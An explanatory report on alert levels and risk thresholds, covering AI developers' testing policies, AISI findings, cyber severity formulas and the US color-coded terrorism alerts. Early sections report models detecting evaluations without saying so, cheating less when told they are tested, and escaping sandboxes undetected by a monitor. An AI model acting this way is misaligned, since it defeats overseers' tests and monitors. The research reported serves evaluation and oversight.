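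The new rule put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the level low. JTAC had done the opposite in May 2005, when it decided it could not hold a higher level without some sign of attack planning. Under Anthropic's rule, JTAC would have stayed at "severe general" that summer. But it would probably have stayed there permanently, because no intelligence agency can show that nobody is planning an attack.

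Model testing is heading for a similar difficulty. In its February 2026 account of the policy, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, since a model may know a lot of biology and still be of limited help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

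A test that every new model passes is as uninformative as an indicator that goes off every week, because it cannot help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Precaution was still reasonable in May 2025 because the potential harm was very large and the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented them at reasonable cost. When safeguards cost little and the potential harm is catastrophic, the threshold in the formula above can be far below any probability that the tests could establish. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it tightened security because it could not rule out that its Astra models had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

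The argument gets weaker as the safeguards get more expensive, because a company needs better evidence before it acts when false alarms cost it more. Few outsiders find the argument persuasive either. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would convince governments and other companies to act too, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers also have to worry that a model will behave differently because it detects the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published new evidence on this problem in December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). AISI found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

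In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that an evaluator was reading that text.

The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. A model that suspects a test nearly every time might have the same suspicion in real use, and then its test results could still be a fair guide to how it behaves there.

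There is a little evidence about behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found cases in which awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published almost nothing on the direction or size of the effect.

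A small experiment suggests that the related model Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, which it took in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a few days on the work, tested a single task, and calls it very tentative.

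If the numbers are about right, though, a tester whose setup reveals that it is a test could easily see no cheating from a model that cheats in a third of its ordinary runs. A model that cheats 34% of the time would get through 20 independent runs without cheating about once in 4,000 attempts. If it cheated only 7% of the time, it would do so in almost a quarter of attempts.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most in tests of what it chooses to do, such as whether it cheats or resists oversight. In tests of what it can do, awareness matters only if the model deliberately performs badly. Awareness is therefore less of a problem for the capability thresholds for weapons than for the judgement that a model would not carry out sabotage.

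Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it suspected it was being tested, but this is becoming less dependable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also do more without writing anything down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

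### A threshold that is hard to measure

Sometimes the threshold itself is the difficulty. Anthropic wants stronger safeguards once AI systems can automate AI research, because progress could then speed up so much that every other danger arrives sooner. Its current policy counts the threshold as reached in either of two cases.

In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). In the second, AI progress doubles in speed, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

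Anthropic defines "double" as making as much progress in one year as previously took two. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement each year, the doubled rate is 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

Applying this requires reducing AI progress to one number, estimating how fast it would have gone without AI's help, and separating the effect of automation from that of more staff or more computers. Nobody can make these estimates precisely. The comparison with the past must also cover at least three generations of models, and the abilities that count as progress may have changed over that time.

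Anthropic has revised the wording twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It described the April revision as mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant all along. The July revision addressed a case raised in discussion, where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

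The July wording excludes cases where AI researchers only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, and AI researchers bring it back to ninefold. On Anthropic's definition they have doubled the rate of progress, because one year now brings the improvement that would have taken two (3 × 3 = 9). But the overall rate is unchanged, so this case fails the second test.

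Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. This is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold, unless the AI could also replace its researchers. If the chip shortage then ended, progress could jump to 81-fold a year with little warning. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", lets Anthropic act on a forecast, but forecasting the end of the shortage would also take judgement. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding.

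These estimates matter because the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable" in the company's rules on outside review and on delaying development when it is ahead of its competitors.

### Incidents as evidence

After a model's release, incidents provide evidence that tests cannot, but only if somebody notices and reports them, and some may go unnoticed. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (environments meant to confine a model), researchers told models to escape while a monitor watched only their actions. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

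Once people notice an incident, the law determines whether it must be reported. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and compared them with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They then worked through ten incidents, considering what evidence would have been available at each point. Under their criteria, five incidents warranted full escalation, two warranted a lesser alert and three warranted no action.

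A summary of Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* describes three design patterns that cause rules for triggering an international response to miss serious incidents.

- Requiring proof of harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft but never see what they do with the model. Yet as Gomez and colleagues read the California law, a theft counts as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.
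- Judging each incident separately. At its peak, users of the Grok chatbot were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might rate as a moderate harm, but the total was severe. EU rules for banks already require them to add together computer failures that have the same cause.
- Using legal definitions that nobody can test quickly. The AI Act covers infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer would have to identify all of those laws and decide what breaks each one before it could tell whether it had an incident to report.

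The full paper adds a fourth pattern, treating a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date, so a rule written for events either never applies or always applies. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An unusual change in the rate of harm would then trigger escalation.

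The first pattern seems the most serious for catastrophic risks, because by the time harm is proven, it may be too late to prevent. The case for the other changes is harder to judge on this evidence. Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents that people had already thought worth documenting, so their exercise can reveal misses but provides little evidence of how many harmless events the wider rules would also catch. Dangerous incidents are presumably rare among everything developers observe, so false alarms could outnumber real ones, as they can with rare attacks. Estimating the number of false alarms would require records of ordinary use, which mostly only the developers have.

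## Cyber alert levels computed by formula

JTAC's analysts use their judgement to weigh a terrorist group's intentions, capabilities and timescale, and two good analysts can reach different answers. Some cybersecurity bodies have tried to avoid this by scoring each consideration and adding up the scores. Cyberattacks seem better suited to scoring than terrorism, because defenders see them every day and can check how well their machines are protected.

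### From four scores to a colour

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns American state and local governments about cyberattacks. The Center for Internet Security runs it and publishes the five-colour alert level. BRADD's *Cyber ESF 17 Overview* (2025), a set of slides for emergency planners in Kentucky, gives this formula for the level:

Severity = (criticality + lethality) − (system countermeasures + network countermeasures)

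Criticality is how important the targeted machines are, and lethality is how much control or damage the attack could achieve. System countermeasures are protections on the machines, such as security updates, and network countermeasures are protections around them, such as firewalls.

Kentucky's slides describe each colour in words but give no score ranges, so the ranges in this table are only illustrative. If analysts score each input from 1 to 5, the result falls between −8 and +8, a range that divides about evenly among the five colours.

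| Illustrative score | Level | Kentucky's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to −5 | Low (green) | Nothing beyond the usual hacking and viruses |
| −4 to −2 | Guarded (blue) | Attacks are possible, but there is no known way to carry them out or they have had no significant impact |
| −1 to 2 | Elevated (yellow) | Attacks are causing moderate damage, or significant damage is a strong possibility |
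| 3 to 5 | High (orange) | Attacks are causing a high level of damage, or severe damage is a strong possibility |
| 6 to 8 | Severe (red) | Attacks are causing severe or widespread damage to critical infrastructure |

Suppose attackers are using a newly discovered flaw to take full control of state governments' email servers. An analyst might give criticality a 4, because email is important but the network can run without it, and lethality a 5. Many servers lack the security update, so system countermeasures get a 2. Firewalls stop some of the attacks, so network countermeasures get a 3. The severity is (4 + 5) − (2 + 3) = 4, which is orange. If most governments then install the update and system countermeasures rise to 4, the severity falls to 2, which is yellow.

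A colleague whose score for each input was within one point of this analyst's could get any result from 0 to 7, a range that includes yellow, orange and red.

The formula also lets any input make up for any other. An equally lethal attack on an unimportant machine with hardly any protection scores (1 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 4, the same as the attack on the email servers.

By 2003, network defenders were using nearly the same sum to judge attacks on single machines. Buckley (2003), in *Intrusion Risk Assessment*, applied it to an attack on a core router, scoring each input from 0 to 5. The router scored 10 with no defences and 0 with full defences. Buckley called the result the probability of a successful attack, whereas Kentucky's planners call it severity. The two differ because an attack can be almost certain to succeed and still do little harm.

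The owner of a single router can look up its defences. But MS-ISAC serves thousands of governments, some with full-time security teams and others with nobody who installs updates. One score for "system countermeasures" has to represent all of them, and nobody has the data to calculate it.

The score can also conflict with the verbal definitions. *Cybersecurity threat level*, published by Washington State's technology agency, rates a critical flaw "guarded" (blue) if attackers are exploiting it but have had no significant impact. The attack on the email servers could therefore be blue by the definition and orange by the illustrative score in its first days, and an official would have to choose between the two.

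### Whether anyone still does the sum

The Center for Internet Security still maintains the indicator. In late 2026 it stood at "elevated", based on the Center's review of July to September. The Center's *Cybersecurity Threats* attributes the level to 43 security advisories in the quarter (12 of them about flaws attackers were already exploiting), more incident reports from state and local governments, and Iranian attacks on water-sector equipment. The document does not give scores for the four inputs.

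It is unclear whether the Center's analysts still use the formula. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *MS-ISAC Current Threat Level* attributes the level to a "threat severity formula", but the Center for Internet Security's *Alert Level Information* now defines the colours only in words. Yellow means attackers with confirmed capability and intent are targeting particular state or local governments. This definition is much closer to JTAC's criteria than to the formula's four inputs.

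States can set their own levels on the same scale, and they seem to do so by judgement. In New Hampshire, two state bodies choose the colour jointly, according to the Department of Information Technology's *Cyber Security Alert Level*. The Center for Internet Security's *HSIN Cyber Alert Map* explains how states post their levels on a map. An official picks a level from a menu and types in an explanation, and the instructions include no calculation.

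The colours also reflect both threatened damage and damage already done. In Kentucky, a strong possibility of severe damage is enough for orange, but New Hampshire requires major damage or disruption to have been identified already. The same danger could therefore be orange in one state and blue in the other.

### Scoring an incident that has already happened

The US government's National Cyber Incident Scoring System avoids this mixture by rating only incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses it to decide which victims should get its limited help first. LIFARS (2018), a security company, lists its eight factors:

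- functional impact, or how far the incident stops the victim from working;
- observed activity, or what the attacker has done so far;
- location of observed activity, or which part of the network the attacker has reached;
- actor characterization, or who the attacker seems to be;
- information impact, or what data the victim has lost;
- recoverability;
- cross-sector dependency, or how much other industries rely on the victim;
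- potential impact, or how bad the incident could become.

For each factor, an analyst picks a response that has a set score. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the system combines these scores into a weighted average from 0 to 100. Analysts also consider whether several incidents belong to one campaign.

The weights can determine which victim ranks first. In a simplified example with two factors, suppose ransomware has shut a county's offices, which scores 80 for functional impact and 20 for potential impact. Intruders have also entered a power company's network without disrupting it, which scores 20 and 90. If functional impact has a weight of 60% and potential impact 40%, the county's total is 56 and the power company's is 48. With the weights reversed, the totals are 44 and 62. Both sets of weights are defensible, and the facts of the incidents can't establish which is right.

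The government has not published its own weights. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its settings are "notional", and US-CERT advises organisations to change them to suit their own needs. Outsiders therefore cannot check a particular federal score.

Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, a federal agency that reports an incident receives a rating for that incident within an hour. The attacker's identity and the potential impact are often still guesses then. The rating may still be good enough to decide whom to help first, because CISA needs only a rough order and can change it as evidence comes in.

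### The severity schema of 2016

The score corresponds to a level in a schema that the Obama administration published with Presidential Policy Directive 41 in July 2016. CISA's *Cyber Incident Resource Guide for Governors* (2023) uses the same level names for its ratings.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or inconsequential |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy or other national interests |
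| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the stability of the government or American lives |

The government calls an incident at level 3 or above "significant" and normally forms a group to coordinate the federal response. It formed one in December 2020, after intruders hid spying software in updates from the company SolarWinds. The victims' systems mostly kept working, so a score that relied heavily on functional impact would have underrated the incident.

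The Department of Homeland Security uses a formula to rate how severe an incident is, but it also consults companies and industry leaders, according to the National Governors Association's *State Cyber Disruption Response Plans* (2019). The association reviewed fifteen states' plans and found that even states using the same schema might rate the same incident differently. Wisconsin leaves the level to a senior official's discretion.

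### Britain's categories

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also rates incidents that have already happened, but its six categories, introduced in 2018, are defined in words, with no published formula. Category 6 covers an attack on one person or early signs of an attack on a small organisation. Category 1, a national emergency, covers sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security that leads to deaths or severe economic or social consequences. The category also determines who responds, from local police for Category 6 to ministers for Category 1.

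The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a separate British non-profit, does use numbers to rate cyber incidents. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) reported the launch of the centre's 1-to-5 scale. The ratings depend mainly on an incident's cost and the share of British organisations affected. After hackers halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025, the centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and put the incident in category 3.

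Money gives the scale a common unit, which MS-ISAC's four inputs lack. But the centre published its rating in October, about seven weeks after the attack, which is soon enough for insurers but much too late for anyone deciding whether to send help.

### Scales that fell out of use

The United States once had a national alert level for cyber threats that had not yet caused an incident. The interim National Cyber Incident Response Plan of September 2010 included a four-step National Cyber Risk Alert Level, from "guarded" to "severe". The final plan of December 2016 used the incident schema instead. The government does not seem to have published a reason for dropping the alert level.

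The change left a gap because an incident schema cannot be used to warn people before an incident. CISA has partly filled it with advisories and with campaigns such as "Shields Up" in 2022. MeriTalk reported that CISA's outside advisers voted in September 2023 to recommend a round-the-clock national cyber alert system. Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director who led the work, insisted that the alerts should tell people what to do. According to The Record, he did not want "another color warning system that can be ignored". That is a documented reason to avoid colours, but he gave it years after the government had dropped the alert level.

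The SANS Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service staffed largely by volunteers, used a public four-colour dial called Infocon, unrelated to the Pentagon's INFOCON. The dial mainly tracked disruption to the internet as a whole, and red meant a large part of it had lost connectivity. That suited the worms of the early 2000s, which could flood networks within minutes, but ransomware and data theft can ruin a company without slowing the internet. This may be why people paid the dial less attention, though SANS does not seem to have given a reason.

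Other designers hoped to calculate a national level automatically. Enterprise Networking Planet's *The CyCon Defense Model* described sensors that would detect attacks and report them to one centre, which would weight the attacks by factors such as intensity and value. The proposal included no means of creating that centre. Somebody would also have had to persuade thousands of organisations to send reports before a formula could combine them.

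### Where the judgement goes

Even a formula with published weights depends on judgement. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its maintainers, the CVSS-SIG, found that scores from the first version clustered around a few values, so they reworked the formula with help from government statisticians to spread the scores out. They may well have improved it, but they had to judge what a sensible set of scores would look like before choosing the arithmetic.

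A single input can also dominate the result. Idaho National Laboratory found that the final rating depended heavily on "target distribution", the share of an organisation's systems that have the flaw. In the second version of the scoring system, an analyst multiplies the score by 0.25 if up to 25% of the systems have the flaw, by 0.75 if between 26% and 75% do, and by 1 if more do. A flaw that would otherwise score 10 therefore gets 2.5 when 25% of the systems have it and 7.5 when 26% do. Few organisations know their systems well enough to tell 25% from 26%.

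So people still use judgement to set a formula's inputs, its weights and the boundaries between levels. But the formula can make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. If one analyst's sum comes to 4 and another's to 7, they can compare inputs and discover that they disagree only about how many servers have the update, which they can check. Two JTAC analysts who disagree over whether the level should be "substantial" or "severe" may find this harder. The formula only helps in this way if people can see the inputs, which the Center for Internet Security and CISA do not publish.

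### What an AI score would need

An AI version of MS-ISAC's formula would need similar inputs. Criticality would be the size of the possible harm, and lethality would be how much the model helps someone cause it. The countermeasures would be the safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and those around it, such as filters, identity checks and protection against theft. Developers have some evidence about the model's abilities and its safeguards, but they can't subtract one from the other because they have no common unit for measuring them.

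*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends a method that does not need one. A developer first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then pairs a measurable danger threshold with a measurable standard for safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they cannot, development or deployment stops.

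A hypothetical developer might require its filters to block 99.9% of dangerous requests once a model passes a certain biology test. If users made 10,000 such requests a year, about ten would get through, compared with about 100 at 99%. The developer would have to show that ten successful requests a year kept the risk within its tolerance. Nobody could judge whether 99.9% was strict enough unless the developer had stated that tolerance.

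Pairing also prevents the kind of trade-off that MS-ISAC's sum allows. If each safeguard had its own minimum, a developer could not make up for a weak filter with excellent protection against theft.

Developers are far from having these numbers. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

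Some companies put a number on severity, but a risk tolerance also needs a probability. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it hard to question that level or notice when the company raises it.

Part of the problem may be that nobody yet knows how to do better. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, but that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods researchers are still developing. That would explain why companies leave out probabilities better than it explains why their wording is vague, since a company can describe a measurable test result without knowing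 how likely a catastrophe is.

The ratings measure only whether a company has written a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic and Google have also revised their frameworks since the ratings were made. The ratings come from a formula, but SaferAI's researchers chose its criteria and weights and judged each score. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

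## What a level tells people to do: the US colour code

The US government could announce a colour for the whole country but give orders only to its own departments. States, cities and private owners controlled most police forces, hospitals and likely targets, so HSAS depended on people who were free to ignore it. Federal officials never settled what they wanted those people to do.

### Five colours and their measures

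Bush's directive of March 2002 listed a few measures for each colour, which federal agencies "should consider" alongside their own plans. The Department of Homeland Security's *Citizen Guidance on the Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) gave households a similar list. In both, each colour added to the measures for the colours below it.

| Colour | Suggested to federal agencies, 2002 | Suggested to households, 2009 |
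|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | Train staff, rehearse plans, look for weak points in buildings | Write a family emergency plan, put together a supply kit |
| Blue (guarded) | Check communications with command posts, update emergency procedures | Replace out-of-date supplies, report suspicious activity |
| Yellow (elevated) | Watch critical sites more closely, coordinate plans with neighbouring areas | Check the phone numbers in the plan, practise other routes to work or school |
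| Orange (high) | Take extra precautions at public events or consider cancelling them, limit access to threatened buildings | Be careful when travelling, expect delays, check on neighbours who may need help |
| Red (severe) | Close public buildings, restrict transport, move specialist teams into position | Follow local officials' instructions, be ready to shelter or evacuate |

Most of the useful advice for households is in the green row. A family that had followed it had little left to do at yellow, the lowest national level ever set. The American Red Cross' *National Homeland Security Threat Levels* (2003) offered its own recommendations because people across the country were still asking what "yellow" meant for a family, a school or a business.

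An official who worked on HSAS told the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, whose *Color Bind* (2007) is the fullest study of the system's failure, that the White House meant to publish the five levels and then give agencies and local officials twelve months to say what they would do at each. The president's security council would then adjust the levels to produce the actions it wanted. But the agencies and local officials had more pressing work and never wrote the protocols, and the colours went into use without them.

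### Three orange alerts

The GAO auditors who examined how Washington chose a colour also asked what happened after it changed. They sent questionnaires to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about three orange alerts: 17 March to 16 April 2003, 20 to 30 May 2003, and 21 December 2003 to 9 January 2004. Twenty-six agencies and 43 states or territories replied, though some skipped questions.

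GAO found that 16 of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states had heard about at least one of the three changes in alert level from the media before DHS told them. In May 2003 the media reported the move to orange before officials had decided on it, because DHS had invited reporters to a press conference and they guessed the reason.

When official notice came, it was usually general. In March 2003, 35 of 42 states received general information about the threat, but only nine learned which regions or industries it concerned and only six learned when an attack might come. By December, 22 states were told the regions or industries and 17 were told the timing. The number that received advice on responding to an attack rose only from eight to ten.

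Federal agencies mostly did more of what they were already doing. GAO's preliminary report, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2004), covers all the protective measures that 15 agencies had in place during the third alert. The agencies had introduced about 13% of these measures for the alert, stepped up 49%, and left 37% unchanged. They explained that they had been operating at a high level of security since September 2001. A typical response was to send guards on patrol more often. Two agencies did this without paying for more guards by closing an entrance and reassigning the guards who normally stood there.

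The states' responses varied more. Sixteen of 40 mostly stepped up existing measures, six mostly introduced new ones, five mostly changed nothing, and the other 13 did some of each. One local government did nothing because it had no information about possible targets. Another said its emergency staff were too busy with ordinary work, such as answering 911 calls. Three states complained that DHS had asked them to protect particular sites, some of which had shut down.

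Vague notices also made it hard for agencies to know when to stop their extra security measures. When the third alert ended, nobody told one federal agency whether Washington was to stay on alert, so it kept its orange measures in place for another week. Some agencies and states reported that more than a few days at orange exhausted their security staff, which they called "code-orange alert fatigue".

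None of this shows whether the extra security worked, and DHS made little effort to find out. After the third alert, 33 of 40 states said DHS had asked what measures they had taken, but only eight said it had asked whether those measures were effective.

### What an orange alert cost

GAO calculated that the alerts cost individual federal agencies from about $190 to about $3.7 million extra per day, mostly for overtime and additional guards. Each of the first two alerts cost most of the agencies that reported costs less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year. GAO trusted these numbers only as a rough guide. Five of the six agencies that took some of their figures from their accounting systems had serious flaws in their financial management.

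The larger estimates were even less reliable. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending $69.5 million a week during the alert of March 2003. It had asked its 1,185 members how much extra they were spending, without explaining what to count, and 145 answered. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the national cost at $1 billion a week. He had divided the money Congress provided for Operation Liberty Shield, a security programme during the invasion of Iraq, by the number of weeks the programme lasted, so his figure measures a wartime budget rather than spending on an orange alert.

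States' claims for federal money might have given a better figure, but states had two years to file and some never did. One state estimated that the March alert had cost it and its local governments $3.7 million, but could document about $1.3 million of that. DHS never added up the claims, and GAO doubted that a total would have meant much.

DHS had poor figures for the cost of an alert and almost none for the harm it prevented, so it could not judge whether an orange alert was worthwhile.

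### Why naming a colour does not persuade

Since states and companies could ignore an alert, Shapiro and Cohen argue, it had to convince them that protection was worth the money. In the simplest version of their model, terrorists are equally likely to choose any of the N sites that an alert covers, so

chance that a given site is hit, after an alert = chance of an attack, after an alert ÷ N.

The owner will pay for guards if they cost less than the chance of an attack on the owner's site multiplied by what the owner would lose. Suppose the chance of an attack somewhere is 8.3%, as in the earlier example of a rare-event alarm, and the alert covers 10,000 sites. An attack would cost an owner $100 million, and a week of extra guards costs $10,000. The owner's expected loss is 0.083 ÷ 10,000 × $100 million, or $830, so even guards certain to stop an attack would not be worth $10,000. If the alert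 covered only 50 sites, the expected loss would be $166,000, and the same guards would be well worth hiring.

The government can therefore persuade owners by sharing evidence that narrows the list of targets, but this may expose its sources. It also reassures everyone left off the list, who may relax their precautions just as the terrorists look for an easier target.

Alternatively, it can earn enough trust that people act on its alerts. But each alert that passes without an attack erodes that trust. The 8.3% chance of an attack after an alert was calculated by assuming that officials raise the alarm in 5% of weeks when no attack is coming. An owner who has sat through several uneventful alerts may decide that the real rate is closer to 20%, which lowers their estimate of the chance of an attack after an alert to about 2.2%. Alerts that prevent attacks also erode trust, because they look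 like false alarms to the public.

Shapiro and Cohen still prefer trust, which they would build by negotiating in advance. DHS would agree with states, cities and companies on a list of specific measures, such as escorting shipments of hazardous chemicals or doubling the guard at named plants. They would also agree on how strong the evidence must be before DHS asks for each measure, with the most disruptive ones needing the strongest evidence. A chemical company asked to double its guard could then infer how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. The idea is based on psychological research, which finds that people more readily accept decisions they cannot check when they think the procedure is fair.

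Negotiating would also expose plans that clash. Before one exercise, a major city planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state if terrorists set off a radioactive bomb, but it had not told the state, which planned to close its highways. Another state had decided to protect its bankruptcy courts from angry farmers, which was probably not what federal officials intended.

### How well the record fits

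Local responses faded with repeated alerts. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing as unusual for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert, then stayed at yellow for later ones. In polls from 2003 that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of people could name the current colour, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Public suspicion that politics influenced the alerts probably weakened responses further.

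Lost trust is one explanation, but tight budgets and vague warnings would have produced much the same pattern. Utah, for example, held back because it had no specific information. The fall in federal costs is ambiguous too. Daily costs fell between the first and third alerts at 11 of the 15 agencies that reported both, but five of the 11 told GAO that they had less to add because they had improved their everyday security. One said that better information had let it choose suitable measures instead of general ones. This supports Shapiro and Cohen's point about sharing evidence, but it is only one agency.

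The federal agencies also complicate the argument, because HSAS was binding on them and they still introduced few new measures. This was partly because they were already well guarded. But the directive also left each agency to write its own measures, so the power to give orders would not have helped much until somebody decided what to order. France had made those decisions, and at each level of its Vigipirate plan, officials carried out set tasks, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags or adding checks at government buildings.

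### The task force of 2009

In July 2009 the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, ordered a 60-day review of the Homeland Security Advisory System (HSAS). The task force that carried it out included governors, mayors, police chiefs, business executives and former homeland security officials. It found that HSAS had worked poorly for the public but reasonably well for institutions, many of which had by then written detailed plans for each level.

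The task force's assessment was more favorable than that of Shapiro and Cohen, who had met nobody during their research who thought HSAS was effective. Some task force members had worked on the system and may have been inclined to defend it. But the two views are compatible if the main benefit came from writing the plans and not from the alerts. Shapiro and Cohen also credited HSAS with giving officials a common language.

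The task force split evenly on the colours. Half the members thought them clear and powerful enough to keep as one part of an alert, and the other half thought they had lost too much credibility. All agreed that the colours could stay only with substantial reform. They proposed that DHS should:

- alert only the region or industry under threat;
- describe the threat, how credible its source was and what the government was doing about it;
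- give the public something to do;
- cut the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the normal state;
- return to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified a longer alert;
- tell the country afterwards what had become of the threat.

The task force also wanted written criteria for raising an alert and a dedicated staff, neither of which HSAS had acquired in seven years.

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the meeting at which the council, which advises the secretary, unanimously approved these proposals. Harold Schaitberger, a council member who led the national firefighters' union, said that unless he was wrong, New York, Washington and presumably most other big cities had been at a "permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman, William Webster, replied that he thought most of the country was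 at yellow and aviation was at orange.

More than a year later, DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* web page still showed yellow for the country and orange for flights, with advice to prepare an emergency kit and stay vigilant. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Schneier (2009) had argued that an alert is ineffective if it frightens people without giving them anything to do, and that it even does some of the terrorists' work for them. Napolitano announced the end of the colours in January 2011, and NTAS replaced them that April.

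### NTAS: from silence to bulletins

NTAS adopted much of what the task force had proposed. It had no standing level. DHS would issue an alert only when it had a credible threat to describe, and would include what the government was doing, what people should do and when the alert would expire. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* describes the two grades of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is also specific and impending. DHS's *NTAS Public Guide* cautioned that even then the details might not be known.

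DHS issued no alerts for more than four years, not even in April 2013, when two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon and the bombers were at large for days. An agency that promises to issue alerts only when it has specific information will rarely issue one, because most of what it knows about terrorism is not specific. WSVN, a Miami television station, later said in *Homeland Security bulletin warns about armed drones threat to aviation* that the colours had lasted until 2015.

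In December 2015, DHS added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends, and issued one immediately. The next followed the June 2016 attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack* called it only the second NTAS announcement.

Bulletins brought back some of the vagueness of the colours. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* reported the seventh bulletin since January 2021, which warned of a "continued heightened threat environment" and replaced another that was about to expire. Officials have to reconsider a warning when it is due to expire, but they can keep renewing it indefinitely.

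On 22 June 2025, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) again warned of a heightened threat environment, this time for three months. DHS (2025) said in its announcement that there were "no specific credible threats against the homeland". A hospital manager who read both could reasonably have concluded that the country was at something like yellow.

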